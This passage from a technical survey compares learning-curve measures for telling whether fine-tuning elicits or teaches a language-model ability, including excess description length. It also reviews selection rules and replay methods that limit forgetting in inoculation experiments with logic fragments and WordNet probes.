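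Epsilon sample complexity is $N(s)$ with a target loss instead of a target accuracy. It doesn't depend on the shape of the curve before the target, so two models that both need 1,000 examples get the same score even if one of them had nearly reached the target after 50. Surplus description length distinguishes them because the slower model's loss stays higher for longer.

Surplus description length also avoids a problem with plain code length, which grows for as long as the experiment continues. Some labels can't be predicted perfectly, for instance because people disagree about them, and each of these takes some bits to send even with the best possible model. Surplus description length stops growing once the loss stays below $\varepsilon$.

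The measures can lead to different choices. Whitney and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise handwritten digits from three kinds of input. The losses below are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the target loss is 0.1.

| Input to the classifier | Loss after 60 examples | Loss after 31,936 | Examples to reach target | Surplus description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features from a network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 | 261 |
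| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 | 1,837 |
| Features from a network trained to compress the digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 | more than 1,705 |

The compressed features look best after 60 examples but come last after 31,936. Code length has the same weakness. It also ranks the compressed features first at 60 examples, but strongly favours the features from photographs at 31,936. At 60 examples, the two measures with a target would have picked no winner and shown only that all three inputs need more than 60. Whitney and colleagues see this as an advantage because it stops researchers from ranking models before any of them has learned the task.

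The drawback of both measures is that they require choosing a target loss, $\varepsilon$. If it is lower than the best achievable loss, no amount of data is enough and both measures are infinite. For research, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on all the raw data and using its loss as the target. For a practical system, the target should come from what the system needs to do, such as recognising objects correctly in 80% of video frames. Epsilon sample complexity can also use accuracy, so such a target needs no conversion into bits.

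In their experiments, as in most of those by Talmor and colleagues, they train a small network on fixed representations, but the definitions apply equally well when training changes the whole model.

### How many bits the model has absorbed

Surplus description length needs a target or knowledge of the best achievable loss, and with a few hundred fine-tuning examples researchers may have neither. Donoway and colleagues use the loss that the model actually reaches. Their excess description length, or EDL, is

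$$\text{EDL} = (\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n) - n L_{\text{final}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$ just before the model learns from it, so the first term, in brackets, is the online code length. The second term is the code length for $n$ new labels sent using the finished model, whose average loss on test data is $L_{\text{final}}$. The difference is the part of the training message that improved the model's predictions.

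Suppose the five losses are again 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the finished model has a test loss of 0.4. Then

$$\text{EDL} = 4.5 - 5 \times 0.4 = 2.5 \text{ bits}.$$

Adding up the excess for each example gives the same answer: the losses exceed the final test loss of 0.4 bits by 1.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, for a total of 2.5. On the graph, this is again the area between the curve and a horizontal line, now at the final test loss.

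In practice a model learns from one batch at a time, so each example in the batch contributes its loss from before the update. Later passes through the data add nothing to the first term, because Alice has already sent the labels, but they can still change the final test loss.

If the best possible model would have had a loss of 0.3 bits, the surplus over these five examples would be 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 bits. EDL is lower because this model's test loss stayed above 0.3 bits. EDL would even be negative, at 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 bits, if the model overfitted until its test loss was 1 bit. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL can't be negative on average as long as no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. Large learning rates and excessive training can both violate this condition.

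### Some simple cases

Donoway and colleagues use several imaginary learners to show what EDL does and doesn't measure. The first is trained on random labels. With three equally likely labels, each takes about 1.6 bits to send, and the finished model can't do better on new ones. The two terms cancel and EDL is about zero, even if the model has memorised every training label. Experimenters can use this as a check by shuffling the labels of a real dataset and seeing whether EDL falls to about zero.

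A single example can also be enough to identify the right rule. Suppose a model considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. If the answer turns out to be yes, the model has found the right rule, and its uncertainty has fallen by $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits. Donoway and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that a yes-or-no label can provide more than one bit about the task. That is true of a lucky example but not on average. The answer would nearly always be "no", which eliminates only one rule, so the average gain is about a hundredth of a bit. Their formal result limits a yes-or-no label to one bit, which is correct as an average.

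The case still helps explain why elicitation can take so few examples, because in elicitation the list of candidate rules is short. A model that sees "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". It can do both, and one example shows which the task calls for.

A low EDL may mean that the model learned something important about a small part of the data. If Dave puzzles make up 5% of the test data and learning their rule saves 1 bit on each, the average test loss falls by 0.05 bits. On a test set of only puzzles, it would fall by 1 bit.

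In another case, the model must see examples of several separate concepts before it can handle the task as a whole. If there are ten concepts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to cover them all. The examples that complete the set can help more than the first few, so the EDL per example may rise before it falls.

The last case distinguishes learning a format from learning an ability. Suppose every answer has to begin "The answer is". A model learns that phrase within a few examples and its loss drops sharply, but it may still be unable to work out the answer. EDL per example starts high, falls, and rises again only when the model starts to acquire the ability. A curve that ends too early would show only the fall. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the actual answer.

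### Telling elicitation from teaching

If the model already has an ability, the first examples should therefore elicit most of it, and EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows. If the model lacks the ability, EDL per example may rise before it falls, and total EDL should be much larger.

*Bits That Count*, the companion study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It finds the two patterns across several model families and sizes. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example brought the model to a large fraction of its best performance.

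The more detailed figures come from a preview by Donoway and colleagues, which covers Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. Its best evidence comes from taking a task that a model had to be taught and first training the model on a related skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator symbols. The task then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. This intervention is more convincing than a comparison of existing models, because nobody knows for certain what each of those could already do. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should.

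They also looked at how much a model can learn when only a limited number of parameters are trained. LoRA, a popular and efficient method of fine-tuning, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The EDL above which it starts to do worse than full fine-tuning is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 for teaching. With a million trained parameters, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching.

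For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They count stored facts, while EDL measures improvement in prediction, but the teaching limit of about one bit per added parameter is still of the same order. The elicitation limit is harder to understand. It is about a hundredth of the teaching limit, and it isn't obvious why an added parameter should hold so much less when the model already has the ability. Donoway and colleagues list the theoretical basis of these limits as an open question.

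*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) plots performance against the number of trained parameters instead of the number of examples. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. It seems unlikely that training so few parameters built the ability from scratch. But the result doesn't show that eliciting an existing ability takes little data, because even ten parameters can be trained on a very large number of examples.

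### What a curve can't settle alone

All of these measures depend on the training procedure as well as the model. In the worked example, a higher learning rate might make the early predictions worse and the final ones better, giving a code length of 5 bits and a final test loss of 0.3. EDL would then be 5 − 5 × 0.3 = 3.5 bits instead of 2.5, for the same model and examples. Donoway and colleagues consider this legitimate because training procedures differ in how much they extract from data, but they advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models.

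Using the same training procedure for every model can also bias the comparison. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied the learning rate for six small language models trained with LoRA, and compared the usual rate with the minimum at which training works. The usual rate was 0.9 to 2.8 times that minimum for four of the models, including two versions of GPT-2, and 4 to 16 times for the other two, which were from the Pythia family. Because the usual rate is much closer to the minimum for some models than for others, those models could look less sample-efficient for that reason alone. Tuning the settings separately for each model avoids this bias, but the comparison then depends on how thoroughly the researchers tuned them.

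The choice of which weights to train can also reverse the direction of a curve. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked at examples whose labels human annotators had disagreed about. The loss on these examples rose during training with LoRA but fell with full fine-tuning.

A learning curve also doesn't show how a model gets its answers. ESIM's curve on the numerical pairs in the previous section was very steep, but the model had probably learned only where "more than" and "less than" occur. EDL has the same limitation, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. It counts what a model learns as absorbed information whether the model has grasped the task or found a shortcut that works on the test data. Detecting a shortcut requires new test examples on which it fails.

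A learning curve also doesn't show what happens beyond its last point. In one task from Talmor and colleagues, the model had to pick the oldest of three people from their ages. The whole-word version of BERT started at 33%, the score for guessing, and had a WS of only 41, but it reached 65% with nearly 4,000 training examples. An experiment that stopped at a few hundred examples could easily have missed this improvement.

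The choice of threshold matters most where the curve is nearly flat. In a second experiment, Whitney and colleagues compared layers of ELMo, an older language model, as input for a classifier that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. With all 474,838 training examples, the middle layer gave a loss of 0.08 and the top layer 0.09. Yet to reach a loss of 0.1, the middle layer needed 237,967 examples and the top layer needed all 474,838. Judged by those counts alone, the middle layer is twice as efficient, even though the final losses differ by only 0.01. Some of the factor of two may also come from the spacing of the training-set sizes tested, since one count is almost exactly half the other. Reporting the number of examples for several thresholds, along with the curve, would show how much a claim like "half as many examples" depends on the threshold.

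## Choosing the model that does well on both tasks

To get one point on a learning curve, researchers usually train several versions of a model and report the best one. Richardson and colleagues kept the version with the highest average score on the two tasks. They call this lossless inoculation, but "joint selection" is more accurate, because the chosen version can still do much worse on the original task than the original model did. Liu and colleagues used the original task to decide when to stop each training run, but didn't choose among the finished versions by their performance on both tasks.

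### Generating the fragments

The puzzles about Dave belong to one of eight semantic fragments. A semantic fragment is a small part of English in which every sentence has an exact logical meaning, so a program can write pairs of sentences and work out the correct label for each. Six of the fragments cover basic logic: negation, lists joined by "and", quantifiers such as "everyone", counting, conditionals and comparatives. Most of their templates come from Salvatore, Finger and Hirata (2019), in *A logical-based corpus for cross-lingual evaluation*. Richardson and colleagues extended these from two labels to three and added the conditionals, which work like this:

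| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dave visited Israel, and if Dave visited Israel then Bill visited Russia | Bill visited Russia | entailment |
| Dave visited Israel, and if Dave visited Israel then Bill visited Russia | Bill didn't visit Russia | contradiction |
| Dave didn't visit Israel, and if Dave visited Israel then Bill visited Russia | Bill visited Russia | neutral |

The program fills in names of people and places to make 3,000 training pairs per fragment, plus 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. The names in the test pairs never occur in training.

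The other two fragments test monotonicity, which is how replacing a word with a more general or more specific one affects a sentence's truth. The program's small vocabulary is ordered by generality, so that every poodle is a dog, every dog is a mammal, and anyone who waltzes also dances. The program might start with the premise "All dogs danced". A true sentence with "all" stays true if its subject becomes more specific or its verb more general, so the program replaces "dogs" with "poodles" and labels "All poodles danced" as entailment. Replacing "dogs" with "mammals" gives "All mammals danced", which is neutral because other mammals may not have danced. To make a contradiction, the program negates the verb or changes the quantifier to "no".

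The simple version of the fragment has five quantifiers and at most one relative clause per sentence. The hard version has 14 quantifiers and up to three relative clauses.

### Checking for artifacts with half the input

Templates can easily introduce artifacts, as they did in the numerical pairs of Naik and colleagues. Richardson and colleagues checked for artifacts with partial-input baselines. They removed either the premise or the hypothesis from every pair, trained a small recurrent network on the remaining sentences, and tested it on new pairs with the same part removed. Judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise requires both, so a network that is more accurate than always guessing the most common label must be using an artifact.

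| What the network sees | Logic | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the most common label) | 34.6% | 34.0% |
| Only the premise | 44.3% | 57.4% |
| Only the hypothesis | 49.3% | 56.7% |
| Both sentences | 52.0% | 59.1% |

Richardson and colleagues reasonably concluded that the fragments aren't trivial to solve, and a hypothesis-only network does even better on SNLI, at 69.0%. But the monotonicity pairs clearly contain artifacts, since the network gets 57% with either sentence missing and only about two points more with both.

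BERT does not necessarily rely on those artifacts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but testing whether a model uses it usually takes new examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

A low score wouldn't have proved that the fragments were clean either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) hid the label of each SNLI pair in two code words, one per sentence. For example, B in the hypothesis means entailment if the premise contains A, but contradiction if it contains C. Neither code word reveals the label by itself, but a model given both sentences can score 100% without understanding them.

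They also found a natural example. A version of BERT given only the hypotheses of SNLI scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. Given only "The young boy is crying", it predicted "entailment". Given "camera" as well, it correctly predicted "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to smile.

### The selection rule

For each number of examples $k$, from 50 to 3,000, the researchers train $J$ versions of the model on the same $k$ fragment pairs. The versions differ in learning rate, number of training steps and, for BERT, random seed. If $P_j(k)$ is the score of version $j$ on the fragment and $O_j(k)$ its score on the original task, the rule keeps version

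$$j^* = \underset{j \in \{1,\dots,J\}}{\arg\max}\ \frac{P_j(k) + O_j(k)}{2}.$$

The second round of training uses only new examples and none of the 942,069 benchmark pairs, so nothing in that round trains a version to stay good at its original task. Some versions happen to stay good anyway, and the rule selects them. The researchers still need some labelled benchmark pairs, but only to score the finished versions. The next section covers mixing old examples into the training data instead.

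### What each model lost

| Model | Logic, before | Logic, after | Monotonicity, before | Monotonicity, after | Points lost on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.3% | 98.0% | 62.8% | 97.8% | 1.3 |
| ESIM | 44.3% | 86.4% | 62.8% | 96.5% | 5.9 |
| Decomposable Attention | 42.1% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 93.5% | 6.7 |

BERT, in its smaller "base" size, learned both kinds of fragment almost perfectly and lost very little accuracy on MultiNLI, ending at 83.7%. The two older models learned monotonicity but not all of the logic, and lost four to five times as much accuracy as BERT. Their gains are approximate because the scores before training on the fragments come from versions trained on SNLI, while the scores afterward come from versions trained on MultiNLI.

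The figures are averages over versions of BERT that each learned from one fragment. They don't show what a single copy would lose if it learned from all eight, one after another.

The results also differed greatly between fragments, which the averages don't show. All the models mastered monotonicity without losing accuracy on their original benchmarks. The older models lost substantial accuracy on those benchmarks when they learned comparatives, such as "John is taller than Gordon and Erik, and Mitchell is as tall as John". Decomposable Attention probably lost accuracy because comparatives depend on word order, which it ignores. This can't explain ESIM's loss, since ESIM reads words in order. The length of the comparative sentences may have contributed. They average about 20 words and can list up to 15 people, while the monotonicity sentences average about nine words.

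BERT's lead over the older models may be partly due to the search, which used several random seeds for BERT but not for the others. The selection rule may therefore have had more versions of BERT to choose from.

### When the average accepts a large loss

Suppose BERT starts at 85% on MultiNLI, and the search produces these two versions:

| | Fragment | MultiNLI | Average | Points lost on MultiNLI |
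|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 99% | 80% | 89.5 | 5 |
| Version B | 94% | 84% | 89.0 | 1 |

The rule picks A, which loses four more points than B on general inference but scores five points higher on one kind of puzzle. Most people who wanted a useful inference model would pick B. The equal weights are also arbitrary, and B would win if the puzzle score had a weight below 4/9.

Richardson and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could instead pick the version with the highest fragment score among those whose original score isn't much worse than it could be. With a limit of two points lost, this method rules out A and selects B.

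Choosing by the average is riskiest when the model starts with a very low score on the probe. A model that gains 50 points there can lose up to 50 on its original task without lowering the average. Something like this happened to Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They made pairs by swapping one noun in SNLI sentences. For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", and without "not" the entailment is reversed. They trained four models on pairs with "not" and chose among the versions by the same average.

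| Model | SNLI, before | SNLI, after | Pairs with "not", before | Pairs with "not", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9% | 65.9% | 22.9% | 95.5% |
| Recurrent network | 81.6% | 74.6% | 37.9% | 93.5% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 56.9% | 39.4% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 90.5% | 2.2% | 90.0% |

ESIM lost 31 points on SNLI, yet its average rose from 63.7 to 76.6. None of the new pairs has the label "contradiction", so ESIM may have stopped giving that answer. About a third of SNLI pairs are contradictions, which would roughly account for the loss. BERT was trained on the same data but lost only 0.3 points. Geiger and colleagues chose the model versions by their scores on the test sets, so all the scores after training may be slightly too high.

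Joshi and colleagues tested both rules on a current kind of language model. For the joint rule, they added the gain on the new task to the change on the old ones and chose the version with the highest sum, which is always the version with the highest average too. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,501 questions from the American bar exam. The version they chose with the joint rule gained 23.3 points on the exam and lost 9.9 on the original tasks. Among versions that lost no more than two points on the original tasks, the best gained only 7.3 on the exam.

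Joshi and colleagues also tried self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers with the help of worked examples. Raising the limit from two points to three increased the gain on the bar exam from 8.6 points to 18.5. Choosing two points because it sounded strict would have meant missing more than half of that gain.

Neither rule protects individual skills if the original score is itself an average. The 9.9 points that the model lost in the bar exam experiment are an average over nine categories:

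| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Mathematics | 72.3% | 52.9% |
| Following instructions | 73.3% | 50.4% |
| Writing code | 60.1% | 45.4% |

A developer who cares about mathematics would need a separate limit for it.

Even so, joint selection is much better than ignoring the original task. When Joshi and colleagues trained the same model on chemistry questions, joint selection gave a gain of 34.6 points on chemistry and a loss of 1.4 on the original task. Choosing by the chemistry score alone would have added 2.2 points to the gain and 7.1 to the loss. Choosing the best version within the two-point limit would have selected the same version as joint selection.

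### The cost of the search

Richardson and colleagues wanted a quick method, and each training run often takes only a few minutes, but the method needs many runs. Trying 20 settings at ten training set sizes for each of eight fragments would require 1,600 runs, which at five minutes each would take more than five days on one machine. The same search for a single fragment at a single size takes under two hours.

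This takes a lot of computing with larger models. Joshi and colleagues tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each task with ordinary fine-tuning, and their whole study took about 3,000 GPU hours. They also had to test every version on all nine categories of original skills.

They found two ways to save effort. The first is to start in the middle of the range of learning rates, go lower if the model has lost more than two points on the original tasks and higher if it hasn't, and repeat. This took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the same version as the full search on two tasks, but on the bar exam it found one whose gain minus loss was 2.7 points worse. The second is to score the original skills on three of the nine categories: general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. They picked these three using the chemistry task, and on the other two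 tasks scoring only these led to the same choices as scoring all nine.

Like any tuning, the search also uses up examples, possibly all 1,000 development pairs of a fragment. This matters little when a program writes the pairs for free, but it would matter a lot if lawyers had to write them.

Small test sets are also a problem, because the versions being compared may differ only by luck. One task that Joshi and colleagues used has only 97 test examples, so each is worth about one point. The half-point difference between versions A and B above would be meaningless on a test of that size.

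Richardson and colleagues remark that the versions the rule rejects are often prone to catastrophic forgetting, and more recent experiments support this. When Joshi and colleagues trained the smallest Llama 3.2 model on general knowledge questions, it gained 4.3 points and lost 24.0 on other tasks with one choice of settings, but gained 6.2 and lost 2.7 with another. (A later section explains how the learning rate contributes to this.) BERT's loss of 1.3 points is therefore the result of a careful search, and someone who trains it once with arbitrary settings could see a far larger loss.

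### Logic or templates

The selection rule compares scores, which don't show whether BERT learned logic or just patterns from the program that generated the puzzles. Richardson and colleagues leave this question open.

Some of their results suggest that BERT learned more than particular words. It did well on test puzzles with new names and on monotonicity pairs in which every noun and verb was new. Geiger and colleagues similarly kept the nouns swapped in their test pairs out of the training pairs that contained "not".

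They then tested whether BERT follows the logical rule internally. If it does, it should first determine which of the two nouns is more general, then reverse the answer if the sentence contains "not". They replaced BERT's internal representation of the swapped noun in one pair with the one from another pair, and checked whether the answer changed as the rule predicts. They found four groups of pairs, the largest with 98, in which every such exchange had the predicted effect. Even a group of just over 20 would be extremely unlikely by chance. But 98 pairs are under 4% of the dataset, so this is good evidence that BERT follows the rule for some words and weak evidence that it does so in general. Their search could have missed larger groups.

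Other results suggest that the puzzles require less logic than their labels imply. Decomposable Attention can't distinguish "All dogs saw some cats" from "Some cats saw all dogs", yet it reached 93.5% on monotonicity. Apparently a model can solve most pairs without matching each quantifier to its noun.

Richardson and colleagues also trained models from scratch on one fragment at a time, without SNLI or MultiNLI. These models mastered nearly every fragment, though counting was the hardest, but they scored below chance on the benchmarks. They also did poorly on hand-written examples covering many of the same logical phenomena. Unfamiliar vocabulary may explain part of this, but a model that had learned what "only" and "if" imply should have done better than chance.

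In *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) varied the structure of the sentences instead of the words. They trained BERT on monotonicity pairs with at most one embedded clause, such as "Some animals which chased some dogs ran". It scored 100% on new pairs of this kind, 75% on pairs with two embedded clauses, 55% with three, and 50% with four, which is the score for guessing. Putting "Slowly" at the start of a sentence also lowered its accuracy. When they trained BERT only on sentences with two embedded clauses, it did well on those but no better than guessing on sentences with one or none, such as inferring "Some animals ran" from "Some dogs ran".

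More capacity wouldn't necessarily have helped. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used puzzles made of facts and if-then rules, where the task is to decide whether a statement follows. By setting BERT's weights by hand, they proved that it can represent a correct method, and this version solved every puzzle. They then trained an ordinary BERT on puzzles from a program that picks the rules first, then works out the answers. It scored 95.5% on the hardest new puzzles from this program, but only 57.3% on equally hard puzzles from a program that picks the answers first, then finds rules to fit them. Guessing would score about 50%.

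The logic is the same in both sets, but the statistics differ. For example, a statement is more likely to follow when a puzzle contains more rules, so counting the rules gives a better guess than chance. Training BERT on puzzles from both programs brought it close to 100% on both, but its accuracy on the hardest puzzles fell to 55% after a slight change to one of the programs. BERT's 98% on the Dave puzzles could hide the same weakness, because the training and test pairs come from the same templates. A second set of templates for the same logic, used only for testing, would help show whether it does.

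## Adding old questions to the new training set

Joint selection works only if some version of the model happens to keep its old skills. A more direct method is to add questions from the original task to the new training set. After BERT lost up to 6.5% on MultiNLI, Rozen and colleagues suggested training on both tasks together as a possible remedy. Richardson and Sabharwal tried adding old questions in a study of whether models that do well on science exams can also answer questions about what words mean.

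### The science models and the five probes

Richardson and Sabharwal trained ESIM, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on 34,596 multiple-choice questions, mostly from grade-school science. RoBERTa had already been trained further on reading comprehension exams. The transformers score each question-answer pair separately and choose the highest-scoring answer. Every question has five choices, counting the blank ones that pad out shorter lists, so guessing scores about 20%.

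Science exams depend a good deal on word knowledge. An earlier analysis of one benchmark found that about 20% of its questions involve a definition, and 18% involve knowing that one thing is a kind of another. A model that does well on such exams should therefore have this knowledge, and the five probes test it separately. Here is a shortened example of each:

| Probe | Question | Correct answer |
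|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What does "nestled" mean in "The baby nestled her head"? | position comfortably |
| Synonymy | Which word fits "a grammatical category in inflected languages governing agreement"? | gender |
| Hypernymy (more general) | In "The thief eluded the police", "eluded" is a type of what? | escape event |
| Hyponymy (more specific) | In "they awaited her arrival", what is a specific type of "arrival"? | crash landing |
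| Word sense | What does "gift" mean in "the gift of wit"? | a special talent |

The first four probes come from WordNet, a database of about 117,000 English concepts with definitions, example sentences and links between general and specific concepts. A program makes most of the questions by picking a concept, showing the word in an example sentence and adding a fixed question. The sentence makes the intended meaning clear, so "he cashed a check at the bank" rules out a riverbank. The word-sense probe comes from a free dictionary based largely on a 1913 edition of Webster's, and its wrong answers are mostly other meanings of the same word, such as "a bribe" for "gift".

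WordNet's links also let Richardson and Sabharwal control how tempting the wrong answers are. If the question is what kind of thing a dog is, the program can offer "terrier", which is more specific than "dog", or "wolf", which shares a parent category with it. It can also pick wrong answers from further away in WordNet or at random. Before any training on the probes, RoBERTa scored 88% in one comparison when the wrong answers were random, but only 64% when they were one step above or below the concept.

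The number of steps along these links also measures how difficult a question is. Going from "animal" to "dog" might take one step, and going on to "terrier" a second. Most concepts have no more than five steps above or below them.

Richardson and Sabharwal used at most 3,000 questions from each probe for training and kept the rest for development and testing.

### What the models gained and lost

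Richardson and Sabharwal used about 4,000 science questions to measure the inoculation cost, which is the accuracy a model loses on its original task. The table shows each model's accuracy on the probe before and after training, with the inoculation cost in brackets, in percentage points. The scores after training are for the version of each model with the best average on the two tasks.

| Probe | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
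|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 28.3% → 42.4% (6.27) | 55.7% → 84.1% (1.15) | 77.1% → 89.3% (1.33) |
| Synonymy | 26.1% → 47.3% (6.84) | 60.9% → 79.7% (0.44) | 64.2% → 81.3% (1.31) |
| Hypernymy | 33.0% → 52.9% (5.69) | 51.0% → 82.7% (0.49) | 71.0% → 87.7% (0.74) |
| Hyponymy | 24.8% → 61.1% (5.10) | 27.0% → 88.0% (0.92) | 58.6% → 89.4% (1.64) |
| Word sense | 32.5% → 55.3% (7.09) | 42.9% → 79.1% (2.84) | 55.1% → 85.9% (2.23) |

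After training, both transformers were far more accurate than ESIM on every probe and had lost much less accuracy on science. They still scored 2 to 17 points below estimated human accuracy, which ranges from 87% to 96%.

The hypernymy and hyponymy scores are inflated because Richardson and Sabharwal removed test questions that human annotators had answered wrongly, which probably also removed many of the hardest questions for the models. On the unfiltered development questions, RoBERTa's hypernymy score started at 53.2% and ended at 77.7%, compared with 71.0% and 87.7% on the filtered test questions.

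On two-step hyponymy questions with random wrong answers, RoBERTa made most of its improvement with the first 100 probe examples. Its score rose from 59% to 77% after training on those 100, and to 87% after 3,000.

### When quick learning is evidence of knowledge

Richardson and Sabharwal see RoBERTa's 18-point gain as strong evidence that it already had the knowledge. They argue that a model's score before training is a lower bound on its knowledge, because the wording of the questions is new to it. A few examples familiarise it with the wording. If it then scores well on the probe and still scores well on science questions, they infer that it had most of the knowledge from the start.

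It's quite plausible that the initial score is too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) reviews an experiment by Allyson Ettinger in which BERT had to name the category a thing belongs to, such as "bird" for "robin". Its first guess was right only about 40% of the time, but the right answer was always among its top five. The experiment tested only 18 words, so it is weak evidence about BERT's knowledge in general, but it shows how a model can rank the right answer near the top and still get the question wrong.

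The argument is also more convincing for word meanings than for logic puzzles. A model can learn the rule behind the Dave puzzles from a few hundred examples and apply it to new names. But a question about "nestled" contains no information about what "eluded" means, so a hundred questions can't teach a model thousands of unrelated definitions. If it improves on words that weren't in the training questions, it had most likely already learned something about them.

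This reasoning fails if the questions share a pattern that gives the answers away. To check how much a model could learn from the examples, Richardson and Sabharwal trained smaller recurrent networks directly on 3,000 questions from each probe. These networks contained no pretrained transformer, though their ready-made word vectors gave them some prior information about words. The best scored between 52% and 64%, depending on the probe.

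RoBERTa beat these networks on four of the five probes before it had trained on any probe questions. On definitions, it scored 77.1%, compared with 51.8% for the best recurrent network. This is better evidence of prior knowledge than the learning curve, because the probe examples can't have contributed to RoBERTa's score.

BERT's result on hyponymy is harder to interpret. Its score rose from 27% to 88%, while its science score fell by less than one point, so by Richardson and Sabharwal's criterion it must have known a great deal already. But a recurrent network reached 64% with the same amount of training data, so much of BERT's 61-point gain could have come from the examples. Only the 24 points above the recurrent network's score clearly suggest an advantage from pretraining.

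RoBERTa's gains of 18 points and then 10 fit the pattern that Donoway and colleagues expect from elicitation. But learning the format of the questions also makes the curve rise steeply at first, so the level at which it flattens is better evidence of a model's knowledge than the speed of the early rise.

The inoculation cost is weak evidence about whether the model already had the knowledge it needed. A low cost shows that training hasn't damaged the model's performance on science, so we can fairly treat it as much the same model as before. But a large network may be able to learn new facts without disturbing old ones, so the cost could be low even if the knowledge was new. A high cost doesn't show that the knowledge was missing either, because training can also hurt performance on the original task by giving the model a bad habit, such as answering "contradiction" too often.

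A model's knowledge may be real but narrower than its good score suggests. Rozen and colleagues also trained BERT on sentence pairs like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", where the first entails the second. They made contradictions by removing the object, so that "I baked him a cake" became "I baked him". Before this training, BERT labelled almost every pair as entailment and got only 2% of the contradictions right. Training on 4,000 examples raised this to about 90% and lowered its MultiNLI score by about 2%.

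The improvement carried over to verbs that weren't in the training examples. But BERT did worse on long, complex sentences when it was trained only on simple ones than when it was trained on complex ones. It apparently learned the pattern together with the kinds of sentence it occurred in. Without the test on complex sentences, the quick improvement and small loss on the original task would have suggested a more general ability.

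Knowledge of categories can be fragile too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* also describes an experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, in which BERT named the right category for 68% of singular words but only 44% of plural ones. If BERT labels a robin a bird but fails when the word is "robins", whether it "already knew" the category depends on which wordings a researcher counts.

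### Mixing in ordinary science questions

Richardson and Sabharwal call their method of protecting the original task add-some inoculation. It works as follows:

1. Choose the number of probe questions for training, for example 1,000.
2. Add the same number of ordinary science questions, or twice as many. The training set then has 2,000 or 3,000 questions.
3. Continue training the science model on the mixture, with various settings.
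4. Keep the version with the best average score on the probe and science, as before.

The replay fraction, the share of old material in the training set, is one half when there are as many science questions as new ones and two thirds when there are twice as many. The science questions come from a collection of 6,318 that Richardson and Sabharwal set aside for this purpose but also list among the models' original training data, so it is unclear whether the models had seen these exact questions before or only similar ones.

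The added questions helped BERT and RoBERTa on both tasks, raising the probe scores and reducing the loss on science. However, of the four sets of learning curves for transformers, Richardson and Sabharwal cite one as showing better probe scores and the other three as showing smaller losses on science.

They plot these effects without stating their size. In the table above, the selected transformers lost between 0.4 and 2.8 points on science without any added questions, so preventing all of that loss would have saved less than three points on any probe. The method might help more when someone trains a model without carefully searching for good settings, since that model could lose much more.

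It is less obvious why old questions should improve the probe scores. One possible reason is that many science questions require definitions and categories, so they also train the skill that the probe tests. Another is that adding them makes training longer. With the same batch size and number of passes through the data, adding one science question for each new example doubles the number of weight updates, and adding two triples it. Models trained on small datasets often benefit from more updates, as BERT did in the experiments by Zhang, Wu and colleagues.

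Richardson and Sabharwal varied the length of training for all their models, so the extra updates may not explain much. A more direct check would be to compare training on the mixture with training on probe questions alone for the same number of updates. If the mixture still gave better probe scores, the science questions themselves would explain the improvement.

Adding old questions also makes training longer. A run that takes five minutes on probe questions alone would take about ten with an equal number of science questions added and fifteen with twice as many, and finding good settings takes many runs. Richardson and Sabharwal still consider the method to take little computation, which is reasonable when the training set has only a few thousand questions.

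ESIM had the opposite result. It generally couldn't learn a probe without getting worse at science, and adding science questions made it worse at both the probe and science. It may have been too small to do both tasks well, or its word vectors may have been too weak a starting point. Adding old questions helps only if the model can learn both tasks together.

### Whether better models lose less

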